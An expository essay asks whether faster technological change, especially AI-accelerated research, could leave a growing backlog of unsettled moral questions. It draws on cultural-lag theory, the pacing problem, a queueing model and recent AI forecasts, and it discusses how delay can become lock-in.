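# Whether technological change could outpace society's capacity to settle moral dilemmas

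## The claim and its history

Sociologists, lawyers and philosophers have argued for about a century that technology changes faster than the customs, laws and moral views that govern its use. A stronger claim that has grown out of that work is that new technologies now arrive so quickly that the moral questions they raise could accumulate faster than societies settle them, leaving whoever acts first to decide some of them by default.

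Workplace surveillance shows how long such a question can last. In 1985 the philosopher James Moor, in *What Is Computer Ethics?*, worried that a company's central computer could monitor work on its terminals better and more discreetly than any sweatshop manager. Most offices got rid of those terminals long ago, but people still dispute how closely employers may watch staff through their laptops and phones.

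The claim rests on five premises:

1. Technological revolutions raise moral questions. A *technological revolution* is a cluster of new technologies that changes how most people live or work, as printing, electricity and the internet did.
2. Settling those questions takes time. The *settlement time* of a question is the number of years between a technology's mass use and the settlement of the question.
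3. The *arrival interval*, meaning the years between one disruptive technology and the next, is shrinking.
4. Settlement time is not shrinking as fast.
5. Leaving questions open has lasting costs.

Few people dispute that new technologies raise moral questions or that answers take time, but the other premises are contested. "As fast" here means in proportion. If new questions arrive twice as often but take half as long to settle, a society has no more open questions than before. Those who doubt that settlement can keep up usually appeal to *asymmetric acceleration*, in which technology speeds up more than human thought, learning and institutional schedules do. The premise about lasting harm relies on *lock-in*, in which a decision becomes so entrenched that later generations cannot practicably change it. A sceptic could accept the other premises and reject this one, since people can still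 change their minds while a question is open.

### Lag and backlog

Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish three claims. The first is that law and opinion have always trailed each new technology by a constant lag, say thirty years. An essay in The Bridge (2018) quotes the bioethicist Wendell Wallach as saying that "there has always been a pacing problem". It then turns to acceleration, which worries Wallach and others today. The second claim is that acceleration might lengthen the lag, from thirty years to forty and then fifty. The third is that it might increase the backlog, the number of questions raised by technology that are open at a given time.

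The backlog of unsettled moral questions can grow even if each question takes no longer to settle than before. If every question takes thirty years to settle and a new one arrives every fifteen, two will be open at any time once the process is under way. If a new one arrives every five years instead, six will be open.

There is reason for long-run concern only if the lag or the backlog is growing. If the lag is constant and inventions arrive at a steady rate, a society is always somewhat behind but never falls further behind. It may have good reason to want quicker answers, but that reason is the same as it was a century ago.

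Much of the popular writing is unclear about which claim is meant. *Three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018), a sceptical essay, quotes a well-known line from Larry Downes's book *The Laws of Disruption*: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." That sounds like a growing lag, but the two rates of change have no common unit. Computing power can double without raising twice as many moral questions, and a law that changes in small steps may still change soon enough.

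### What counts as settled

*Legal settlement* is the point after which law on a question stops changing in ways that matter to the technology. *Moral settlement* is broad and stable public agreement on a moral question. It may come before legal settlement, after it, or never. *Dissolution* occurs when a question stops mattering without either kind of settlement, because the technology or business behind it has changed or disappeared. For example, disputes over late fees at video rental shops ended when the shops closed.

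Dissolved questions leave the backlog, so anyone who counts only answered questions will overestimate it. But it is easy to declare a question dissolved too soon. When the office terminal disappeared, for example, the question about monitoring carried over to the devices that replaced it.

Each of these terms involves judgement. Courts and legislatures never stop revising the law, so the definition requires only that their revisions no longer matter to the people who make and use the technology. Two careful historians could judge that differently and date the same settlement ten years apart.

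Moral settlement is harder still, since reasonable people who weigh values differently can disagree indefinitely. No question would ever count as settled if the standard were unanimity, and under a bare majority a question could settle and unsettle from one opinion poll to the next. "Broad and stable" is a standard between these, but any figure used to define it, such as two-thirds support for ten years, is a convention that a researcher has to set before looking at the data. Moor noted that ethical disputes often rest on disagreements about facts, and evidence may resolve those disputes. The rest may never be resolved, even after a statute has ended the practical uncertainty.

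A society can also settle a moral question with the wrong answer. In the early United States, a broad and firmly settled consensus held that forests were there to be cleared. The persistence of that view into an age of railways and large-scale logging became one of the first textbook cases of a society failing to adjust.

### Ogburn and cultural lag

The case comes from the American sociologist William Fielding Ogburn. According to Briggle and Mitcham's *Cultural Lag*, he first formulated the idea systematically in *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature* (1922). Ogburn separated *material culture*, meaning houses, factories, machines and goods, from *adaptive culture*, the customs, beliefs, laws and forms of government through which people adjust to material conditions. When material conditions change, adaptive culture tends to change later, a delay Ogburn called *cultural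 lag*. He put the lag in American forestry at a quarter of a century or more.

He worked through one case in detail, workmen's compensation laws, which pay injured workers a fixed sum without a lawsuit. Under the older law of negligence, an injured worker had to sue and show that the employer was at fault. That suited a time when people worked with hand tools and accidents were few. Railways and factories caused many more accidents, while courts developed strong defences for employers, starting in 1837 in England and 1841 in the United States. One was the rule that an employer was not liable if a fellow worker had caused the injury.

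To measure the lag, Ogburn had to date its start and its end. No statistics of early accidents existed, so he estimated the deaths from the size of the workforce. He applied a death rate of about one per thousand, calculated from 1913 figures, to the 3.5 million men who worked in American manufacturing, mining, transport and trade in 1870, which gave 3,500 deaths a year. He thought even half that rate would have justified compensation laws, and he placed the start between 1850 and 1870. The end was easier to date because no state had a general compensation law in force before 1910, and nearly all the heavily industrial states had one by the end of 1915. The lag was about half a century.

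Germany had a compensation scheme by 1884, so the decades of delay in the United States were not due to the lack of a known solution. Ogburn attributed much of the delay to the fact that workers suffered the injuries but society as a whole had to pass the laws. He also mentioned procedural obstacles, such as state legislatures that met only every second year.

Ogburn expressed an old complaint as a lag measured in years, and he also made a forecast. He reasoned that inventions mostly recombine earlier ones, so new ones come faster as their number grows. If that continued, lags would pile up, perhaps until people swept away many old arrangements at once in something like a revolution. He noted that other forces might limit the process, but the argument that the backlog could grow was already there in 1922. Otis Dudley Duncan's 1959 obituary essay, the Society for the History of Technology's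 *William Fielding Ogburn*, gives a milder summary, in which maladjustment sets off forces that push toward a new equilibrium, and new lags appear as old ones end. On that description, the backlog could just as well hold steady.

### The case against Ogburn

Heather Osborne's thesis *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist* rejects the hypothesis as unmeasurable, unfalsifiable and impossible to replicate. Measurement is a problem even in Ogburn's best case. Records show when states passed compensation laws, but the year in which they *should* have passed them is Ogburn's opinion, supported by an accident rate from four decades later. He admitted that fit between culture and material conditions is a matter of degree, that in many cases its presence is debatable, and that an existing arrangement starts to look late whenever somebody thinks of a better one. By that standard no society could ever be free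 of lag, which is what Osborne means by unfalsifiable.

Osborne also finds selective bias. Ogburn measured one lag carefully, then listed others, including the general property tax, the family, trade unions and elected legislatures. He conceded that proving these would take more research. He didn't count the inventions that people had absorbed without trouble, so his list can't show how common lags are.

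Ogburn also assumed that culture ought to catch up. One of his examples was the Hopi of Arizona, who lived on top of steep mesas. He supposed that they had settled there for protection from raids, noted that the raids had stopped in the 1860s, and concluded that moving down half a century earlier would have saved them much labour. He briefly acknowledged that defence might not have been the reason, but did not consider what else could have kept them there. Osborne calls this way of thinking normative progressivism. Stephen Alter (1988), in *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, thinks it helps explain why the idea of cultural lag was popular from the 1920s through the 1950s, since talk of lags let social scientists take sides on public issues while appearing only to measure them. The debate continued after the idea became less popular, and Brinkman and Brinkman (1997), in *Cultural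 lag*, were still reviewing the points for and against, including whether anyone could verify the theory empirically.

These criticisms seriously damage cultural lag as a general law. They do less damage to a narrower inquiry that measures the time from a technology's mass use to the point when the law stops changing in ways that matter. A researcher can measure this without deciding when a law was needed or whether it was a good one, and can choose the threshold for mass use in advance. To answer the charge of selection, the researcher must list the technologies before looking for lags. Ogburn's half-century then becomes an interval between two sets of dates. Evidence could show whether such intervals are lengthening and whether more of them now overlap.

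*Three short responses to the pacing problem* raises a further objection by tracing part of the worry to technological determinism, the view that technology acts on society from outside. Ogburn did not hold the crudest form of this view, since he allowed that religious ideas, for instance, could change before buildings did. But he thought that most modern change begins with machines. The objection matters little for measuring delays but a great deal for remedies, because people who can shape a technology need not simply wait for it and then adjust.

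### Collingridge's dilemma of control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge examined when people can shape a technology. The writer Evgeny Morozov quotes the book's most famous line in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is apparent, Collingridge continued, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. Marvin Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have altered how cars were built and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Now the harms are obvious, but so many other technologies depend on the car that changing it means changing them too.

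Ogburn treated delay as a period of maladjustment that eventually ended. Collingridge added that delay makes a choice harder to carry out. By the time a society has made up its mind, an answer it could easily have adopted in the early years may be out of reach. This *dilemma of control* provides a mechanism for the premise that delay does lasting harm.

Collingridge thought something could be done about the dilemma. Because he distrusted early predictions, he advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, a property he called corrigibility. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma constantly but engage much less with his remedies, which included keeping several technical options open and reducing the dogmatism of experts. Croy objected that corrigibility costs money,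 and that someone in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. The advice therefore still requires some ability to predict. Croy thought this ability usually develops gradually. The effects of an electric car in 1990, for example, were much easier to forecast than those of the first cars.

The record since 1980 also counts against the strongest form of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control often arrives late and then catches up. Industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and later cleaned them up. Late control tends to work when the technology is new but the way it does harm is familiar. As the article puts it, "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the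 elements". But catching up counts as success only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.

The same article finds regulation harder where the harm depends on how people respond to an innovation, or where the new capability is diffuse and poorly defined. Most of the moral questions here are closer to those cases than to the case of exhaust fumes. Few people needed persuading that smog was bad, but people who disagree about surveillance at work disagree partly about what counts as harm.

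### Moor's policy vacuum

Moor's 1985 essay gives one reason why answers can come late even when everybody is trying to find them. Computers give people new choices, and often no rule covers them, or none that seems adequate. Moor called this a *policy vacuum*. A *conceptual vacuum* often lies behind it, where people do not yet know how to describe the thing they want a rule for.

His example was a policy for protecting computer programs. A program might be the expression of an idea, which copyright traditionally protects, or a process, which is a matter for patents, or something more like an algorithm that nobody owns. Lawmakers also have to decide whether the machine-readable version of a program is a copy of the human-readable one. However fast they work, they cannot write a sensible rule until they have a view on these questions, and that view will determine which programs count as the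 same program.

Moor expected the deepest questions to come up late in a technological revolution. In his introduction stage, people ask how well the new tool does an old job. In the permeation stage, once the tool is part of an institution, they start asking what the job is. In the 1984 American presidential election, television networks used computers to project the winner while people in more than half the states were still voting. The question changed from how efficiently computers count votes to what a fair election is. If Moor was right about the order, anyone who counts open questions early in a revolution will undercount them.

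The argument in Moor's 1985 essay does not require revolutions to come faster. He moved toward that idea in 2005, when he argued that revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and neurotechnology were close and would reinforce one another, and that ethicists should begin work before they arrived. Nanotechnology and neurotechnology have so far transformed less than he expected, so estimates of the time between revolutions should be treated with caution when they rely on technologies still in the laboratory. David Sanford Horner doubts more generally that forecasters can fill policy vacuums in advance, because their information is imperfect, change is discontinuous, and a forecast can alter what people do.

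### Marchant's pacing problem

In 2011 the American legal scholar Gary Marchant made acceleration central to the argument. The *pacing problem* is the claim that technology is speeding up while legal and ethical oversight is not, so the gap between them grows. Marchant went further, holding that the law is, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures deadlock, regulatory agencies struggle to revise their rules, and courts take years over a case. As a result, some technologies are covered by outdated rules and others escape meaningful oversight. He saw two basic solutions, either slowing science down or making the legal system better at adapting.

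Ogburn argued that adaptive culture lags because it responds to changes that come first. Marchant argued that the legal system is late and falling further behind, which can be tested directly by checking whether rulemaking has slowed. But his claim was about legislatures, agencies and courts. Even clear evidence that they had slowed would not show whether society now takes longer to settle moral questions, because public opinion can shift well before or long after a statute changes.

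Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) apply the pacing problem to artificial intelligence in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*. They argue that if AI automates much of scientific research, new technologies will come faster and it will be even harder for governance to keep pace. They attribute the existing delay partly to developers knowing things that regulators don't, technology companies paying higher salaries, and lobbying by firms that benefit from current rules. Each of these could explain why governance trails technology, but would make the lag grow only if it was itself getting worse. If regulators are always outspent by the same margin, for example, the delay may stay constant.

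## Theory: when faster change leaves more questions open

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They call this asymmetric acceleration because the people who have to respond would not speed up to match.

### The compressed century

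In a thought experiment, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" compresses the discoveries, inventions and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific comes in late 1925 and the first Moon landing in mid-1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Second World War starts and ends within seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

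If everything sped up tenfold, including human thought, the same events would happen sooner. Problems arise when some things don't speed up with the rest. For instance, the US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. Its meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine came almost a month after the trial results were announced, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the notice rule may be one reason for the delay.

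They also describe the mismatch the other way round. Technology develops over the full hundred years, but people are awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. That is about a tenth of a normal waking day, so people have as much waking time for each invention as in the compressed decade.

The two cases are equivalent in waking hours, but several generations grow up over a century, and each can take for granted things that its grandparents fought over. In a single decade, the same adults have to do nearly all the adjusting. If moral opinion changes mainly because younger people replace older ones, the compressed decade is much harder.

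Both cases rest on the assumption that human institutions will not speed up, so neither is evidence for it. They show why the speed of technological change relative to institutions matters. How much it matters depends on how many questions arise and how long each stays open.

### Counting open questions

Queueing theory has an exact formula for this, which the American operations researcher John Little proved in 1961. *Little's law* applies to anything that arrives, stays for a while and leaves, such as customers in a shop:

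average number open = arrival rate × average time open

If N questions arise over a very long period of T years, and each stays open for W years on average, their open times add up to N × W years. Dividing by T gives the average number of questions open at once, (N/T) × W, where N/T is the arrival rate. This holds even if questions arrive in clusters and leave in any order, provided that the averages are stable in the long run. It also holds whether people settle a question or it dissolves.

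The numbers in this table are purely illustrative:

| Case | New questions per year | Average years open | Average number open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new question a decade | 0.1 | 30 | 3 |
| Arrivals ten times faster | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Settlement also three times faster | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Settlement also ten times faster | 1 | 3 | 3 |

In this example, even a society that made its courts, legislatures and public debates three times faster would end up with more than three times as many open questions as it started with.

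Even when settlement keeps pace and only three questions are open at any time, people face more questions over their lives. An adult now lives through sixty questions in sixty years, up from six. Unless the questions have become easier, society has to do ten times as much work each year to settle them.

A backlog also takes time to build up. Suppose that arrivals jump to one question a year and each question still takes thirty years to settle. About twelve questions will be open after ten years, and the total will level off at thirty only after three decades. Anyone who looks for a backlog in the first few years of an acceleration will therefore find little, even if a large one develops later.

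### When attention is limited

The table treats the arrival rate and the time open as separate numbers, but a higher arrival rate may lengthen the time open. A legislature has a limited number of sitting days, and the public can follow only a few controversies at once, so past some point each new question delays the others.

A simple model captures this. Let λ be the number of questions that arise each year and c the largest number that a society can settle in a year. Let δ be the share of open questions that dissolve each year. If λ is greater than c, the backlog B changes each year by

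λ − c − δB

At first the backlog grows, because more questions arrive than leave. But the larger it gets, the more questions dissolve each year, and growth stops when the expression reaches zero. The backlog is then

B = (λ − c)/δ

Suppose, again only for illustration, that one question arises each year, society can settle three a decade, and 5% of open questions dissolve each year. Then λ = 1, c = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, and the cap is (1 − 0.3)/0.05 = 14 questions.

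This model has a threshold, which Little's law alone does not. A society that can settle three questions per decade has capacity to spare when only one arises. If more than three arise per decade, it has a permanent backlog. A long record of coping would therefore be weak evidence that the society could cope with a faster rate.

The model also shows why measuring only how long questions stay open can mislead. At the cap, society settles 0.3 questions a year while 0.7 dissolve, so 70% of questions never get an answer. Yet by Little's law the average question is open for only 14 years, less than half the 30 years in the first row of the table, so this society might appear to be doing better.

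The result is sensitive to all three numbers. Doubling the capacity to 0.6 lowers the cap from 14 to 8, while halving the dissolution rate raises it to 28. With no dissolution, there is no cap, and the backlog grows by seven questions every decade.

Faster technology might also make questions dissolve sooner, because products become obsolete sooner. If δ rose tenfold, to 0.5, the cap would be 1.4. This is a serious objection to the idea that acceleration must produce a large backlog. But the objection holds only if questions disappear along with the products that raised them, and the dispute about monitoring workers outlived the office terminal. Dissolution probably speeds up by less than product turnover does, though nobody has measured either rate for moral questions.

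The assumption that capacity is fixed is also doubtful. Courts and other institutions can work in parallel, so a judge hearing a copyright case does not delay a hospital ethics committee. A good precedent may settle a dozen similar disputes. Governments can hire more staff, and AI might help people deliberate. The assumption fits moral settlement better than legal settlement, because broad public agreement requires attention from people who have limited time to give it.

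### Whether new technologies raise new questions

A new technology does not necessarily raise a new question. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that the general law of negligence, fraud, contract and property already covers most new technology, and that legislatures should mostly let judges work out how it applies case by case.

In one of the examples, ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Defamation law has never required that a human compose the words, so libel by a chatbot may be less new than it looks. The law requires that the defendant publish a false and damaging statement and, in most modern cases, be at least careless. In 1983 a Georgia court applied it to a telephone company whose directory had misprinted a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". Dickinson makes a similar case about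 websites that use fake countdown timers to rush customers into buying, which fraud and consumer protection law already prohibit.

Dickinson thinks special statutes tend to age badly. When elevators were new, judges applied the ordinary duty to take reasonable care to accidents. Legislatures still added detailed rules, including a 1901 Minnesota law that required licensed elevator operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

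If Dickinson is right, the arrival rate could be much lower than an estimate based on counting new technologies. Suppose general law already answers nine out of ten apparently new questions. Arrivals in the illustrative model then fall from one a year to one a decade. The permanent backlog disappears because this rate is well within society's capacity.

But general law can narrow a question without settling it. Dickinson concedes that existing law is "not yet settled in its precise application" to the newest technologies. For example, a self-driving car might swerve to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hit another vehicle, even though nobody can identify a specific fault in its design. Dickinson lists several possible legal responses. Courts could leave the loss with the victim, make the manufacturer pay regardless of fault, presume carelessness unless the manufacturer disproves it,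 or compare the car's safety record with that of other drivers, both human and automated. Dickinson does not choose among them. The choice determines who pays for the injury, and people can reasonably disagree about what is fair.

Courts can also take decades to settle a question. The US Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to target people who broke into government and financial computers. A 1996 amendment extended it to practically any machine connected to the internet. The statute punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access", and judges disagreed about whether that included employees who broke their employer's rules on computer use. On the broad reading, checking a social media account at work could be a federal offence. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, in a case about a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for private reasons.

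Dickinson uses this history to warn against laws written for one technology, and the warning is sound, since Congress created much of the uncertainty itself. The history is also evidence against expecting courts to settle such questions promptly. Even counting from the 1996 amendment, the question stayed open for twenty-five years, and lower courts contradicted one another for much of that time.

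General legal principles also cannot settle every moral question. An employer may monitor its staff lawfully and still treat them badly. The law of negligence does not determine whether *digital minds*, AI systems that might have experiences or interests that matter morally, could be wronged. Dickinson's argument is strongest where a new tool does a familiar kind of harm to a familiar kind of victim. It gives less reason to expect few open questions where people disagree about what the harm is or who can suffer it.

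Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology studies, disputes the idea that law trails behind technology. In *The Ethics of Invention* (2016) and other work, Jasanoff argues that the two shape each other from the beginning, a process known as *co-production*. Patent law affects which inventions attract money, and liability rules affect which risks companies take. In 1980, for example, the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a genetically engineered bacterium, which encouraged investment in biotechnology when the industry had hardly begun to sell products.

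Co-production implies that societies can influence the arrival rate λ. Legislators, for example, can raise or lower it through patents, research funding and liability law. Describing society as lagging behind technology can also bias the debate, because it makes inventors seem to set the direction and everyone else seem slow.

The critique does not show that the backlog will stay small, because Little's law holds whatever causes the arrivals. If people spend decades arguing about how a technology should be used, those questions are still open even if governments subsidised the technology and granted patents on it. A legal decision can also create new questions. Allowing patents on living things satisfied investors but gave other people something new to object to.

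### Technology that changes moral views

How long a question stays open may also depend on the technology itself, because using a technology can change what people think about it. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra, 2023) identifies six ways this happens. Technology can give people new options or make a decision easier or harder. It can make new relationships possible, change what people expect of one another, or shift power between them. It can also change how they perceive a situation, through new information or new metaphors.

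Some of these effects are familiar. When letters took a week to arrive, it wasn't rude to leave one unanswered for an hour. Once most people carried a phone, a day's silence could seem like a snub. Expectations changed because replying had become easier. No legislature decided on the change, and few people argued for it.

Larger changes may work in the same way. *Pistols, Pills, Pork and Ploughs* (Jeroen Hopster and colleagues, 2022) discusses "technomoral revolutions", in which technology helps overturn established moral views or practices. The contraceptive pill is a familiar candidate. It made sex less likely to lead to pregnancy, which weakened one of the practical reasons for older rules about sex outside marriage.

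These mechanisms are perhaps the best theoretical reason to doubt that settlement must be slow. If people adjust their views by living with a technology, and new technologies spread faster than old ones did, then views may change faster too. Settlement time would then fall partly because technology had sped up, even without reforms to courts or parliaments.

There are two problems with relying on this. First, people need time with a technology before their expectations become stable, and they may not get that time if technologies are replaced every few years. Second, the same mechanisms can add to the questions that need settling, because a new option can reopen one that people thought they had answered. Danaher and Sætra's taxonomy and Hopster's historical cases make it credible that technology changes moral opinion, but they do not establish how fast it does so or whether it settles more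 questions than it opens.

Views that shift through habit may also settle on a bad answer. People can stop objecting to surveillance because they have heard good arguments for it, or because they are tired of objecting. In either case, the question would count as settled if the new view was widely held and stable, and the backlog would shrink by one. The size of a backlog therefore does not measure how well people reached their answers.

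### Whether technology is speeding up

The argument for a coming acceleration begins with research effort. The number of human researchers has grown by about 4% a year, yet technological progress has stayed roughly steady because each advance makes the next harder to find. Larger research teams also duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that increasing research effort a hundredfold within a year would speed up research only about thirtyfold.

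On these assumptions, they calculate that for technology to advance ten times as fast for ten years, research effort would have to rise immediately to about 21.5 times its present level and then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. By the end of the decade, it would be about 620 times its present level. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after AI systems collectively match human researchers. That growth would be enough for more than three hundred years of progress at current rates.

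Research also needs laboratories, equipment and time. AI can design a drug trial quickly, but patients still have to take the drug for months. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that AI could design better experiments, replace some with simulations and eventually use robots to run others. They add that average progress can be fast even if some fields barely advance. But their conclusion depends on how much research can be done in parallel. In a footnote, they try a more pessimistic assumption, under which extra researchers soon run out of useful things to do. The ten-million-fold increase then raises annual productivity growth only a little more than tenfold, from about 1.5% to 19.6%, and they accept that on this assumption "the case no longer seems clear".

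Mathematics needs no laboratory, so it should be one of the first fields to speed up in this way, and by late 2026 it had done so. In mid-2025, AI's headline achievement in mathematics was a gold-medal score in a competition for high-school students. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open research problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 results were complete solutions and another 27% solved special cases. They estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. In November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude models. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls the hypothesis arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics and finds no precedent for these months in the history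 of science.

This is strong evidence that AI can greatly accelerate research in at least one field, but weaker evidence about technology as a whole, because mathematics has none of the bottlenecks that worry the sceptics.

The more direct evidence concerns AI research itself. In autumn 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The estimate changed their minds, and in November they all forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would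 probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Forecasts that change this quickly are hard to rely on. Less than three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had barely changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that they inferred in November. The group has also overestimated the pace of progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in AI 2027, the group's earlier scenario. They later raised that figure to about 75%. The November forecast also depends heavily on an estimate for a single company, and it includes a warning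 that it was published in a hurry.

Other researchers expect a longer wait. In a discussion reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

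Ogburn's lag in workmen's compensation lasted about fifty years, and 2040 is fourteen years away. If settling a hard question still takes several decades, full automation would arrive before societies had settled most of the questions that are open now, even on Erdil's forecast. The difference between 2027 and 2040 therefore matters less for the backlog than for institutions that could make real progress in ten years but not in one.

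Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that progress in the laboratory translates so directly into social change. In a 2025 essay, he and Sayash Kapoor proposed thinking of *AI as normal technology*. On this view, inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to adopt it are separate processes. Adoption is usually the slowest because organisations have to change how they work. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan holds that the framework remains correct unless a discontinuity occurs, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. Even then, he argues, no milestone a company reaches in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

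Some people who expect much faster progress agree that a model can be less useful than its abilities suggest. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he argues that current models' limited ability to learn makes them less productive, and that it is naive to look at a model such as GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all office work.

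Many moral questions become pressing only when large numbers of people use a technology, so slow adoption would help limit the backlog by giving societies time to work on these questions first. But the AI Futures Project expects the event that Narayanan treats as an exception to happen soon. The evidence from 2026 makes that exception hard to dismiss, though it does not yet show that the rest of the economy will change at the speed of AI research.

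### From faster research to moral questions

Before a discovery raises a moral question for society, someone usually has to turn it into something people can use, and people have to use it in a way that conflicts with an existing rule or somebody's interests. Most discoveries never get that far. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical implications of any of OpenAI's mathematical results, although he expects their ideas to have some practical value eventually.

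The release started a moral argument about OpenAI's conduct. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the company, complaining that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson rejected that complaint but agreed that mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better. The dispute was about what AI companies owe to the people whose field they enter, and it would have been much the same whether OpenAI had solved 200 problems or 600.

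Useful inventions can also arrive in large numbers without raising many new questions. A society that has decided how to test drugs for safety does not have to decide again for each of a hundred new drugs. But if one of those drugs let people live to 150, it would raise new questions about pensions, inheritance and careers. The arrival rate in the model is the rate at which new kinds of conflict appear, and no standard measure of technological progress tracks that.

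The link between a compressed century and a backlog of moral questions is weaker if progress is concentrated in a few fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the world could see a century's worth of progress in a decade even if medicine and particle physics stood still, provided that mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and computational biology advanced enough. But the century from 1925 to 2025 was morally difficult partly because of nuclear weapons, oral contraceptives and genetic engineering. The same amount of progress, concentrated in theory and software, might raise fewer questions, or very different ones.

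The number of moral questions could also grow faster than the number of technologies, because combining inventions can create problems that none of them caused alone. A camera and a program that recognises faces are each fairly limited alone, but together they can identify strangers in the street. Ten technologies make 45 possible pairs, and twenty make 190. Most pairs raise no moral question, but if a small, constant share of them do, doubling the number of technologies will more than double the number of questions.

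A single technology with many uses can have a similar effect. Dickinson's examples of libel by chatbots and crashes by self-driving cars both come from AI. Courts are dealing with them at the same time, and neither dispute depended on AI speeding up the rest of science.

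## Theory: why unsettled questions could matter for the long run

Leaving moral questions unsettled, however many there are, harms the long run only if the delay changes which answers people can still adopt. Most American workers injured before 1910 never received the compensation that later workers did, and no statute could make that up to them. But the delay did not stop the states from passing workers' compensation laws.

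A process is *path-dependent* when its outcome depends on early events that could easily have gone differently. Lock-in is an extreme case. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill favours a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of society becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. The feature can keep changing after it is locked in. MacAskill accepts that no sharp line separates lock-in from ordinary path dependence, so it is more useful to ask how much harder it is to change course after a delay.

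### How a delay becomes permanent

People still have to act while a question is open, and the working rules they adopt can become precedents. The Outer Space Treaty has lasted nearly sixty years with almost no changes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts major new agreements on space by about 2027, and a clause about mining asteroids could become the model for much larger claims. Some early internet rules have also lasted, such as Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for most of what their users post.

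Precedents have less force when few people depend on them and they are easy to replace. A town council can repeal a bylaw at its next meeting, while amending a treaty may take the consent of a hundred governments. A rule's age is also weak evidence of lock-in, since people may have kept it because they still think it is a good one.

Delay also gives people time to build businesses that depend on the lack of rules. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this could happen with AI. Firms that replace workers with AI gain economic power, which they use to influence policy and public opinion, and then gain more. Employers of humans must meet minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, but few equivalent costs apply to AI. The longer AI goes without rules, the more reason firms have to switch to it, and the more they have to lose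 if rules arrive.

Even so, established interests often lose. American employers eventually lost the protection of the old negligence rules, and carmakers had to cut exhaust emissions. In both cases, many of the people harmed could vote, and businesses could comply and still make money. Established interests are much harder to defeat when the people harmed have no political voice or when compliance would end the business.

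Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will benefit from them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise to share power and wealth if they win the race to superintelligence. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. If the value of a share were its square root, for example, the guaranteed 20% would be worth about 0.45 and the gamble 0.2. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

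This window matters only if someone can enforce the bargain, because the winner has to keep its promise after it no longer needs anything from the loser. A government that did not mind risk would also gain nothing from the bargain, since it would value both options at 0.2. New technology sometimes reopens the window by making everybody uncertain about their prospects again, so acceleration could create opportunities for agreement as well as end them.

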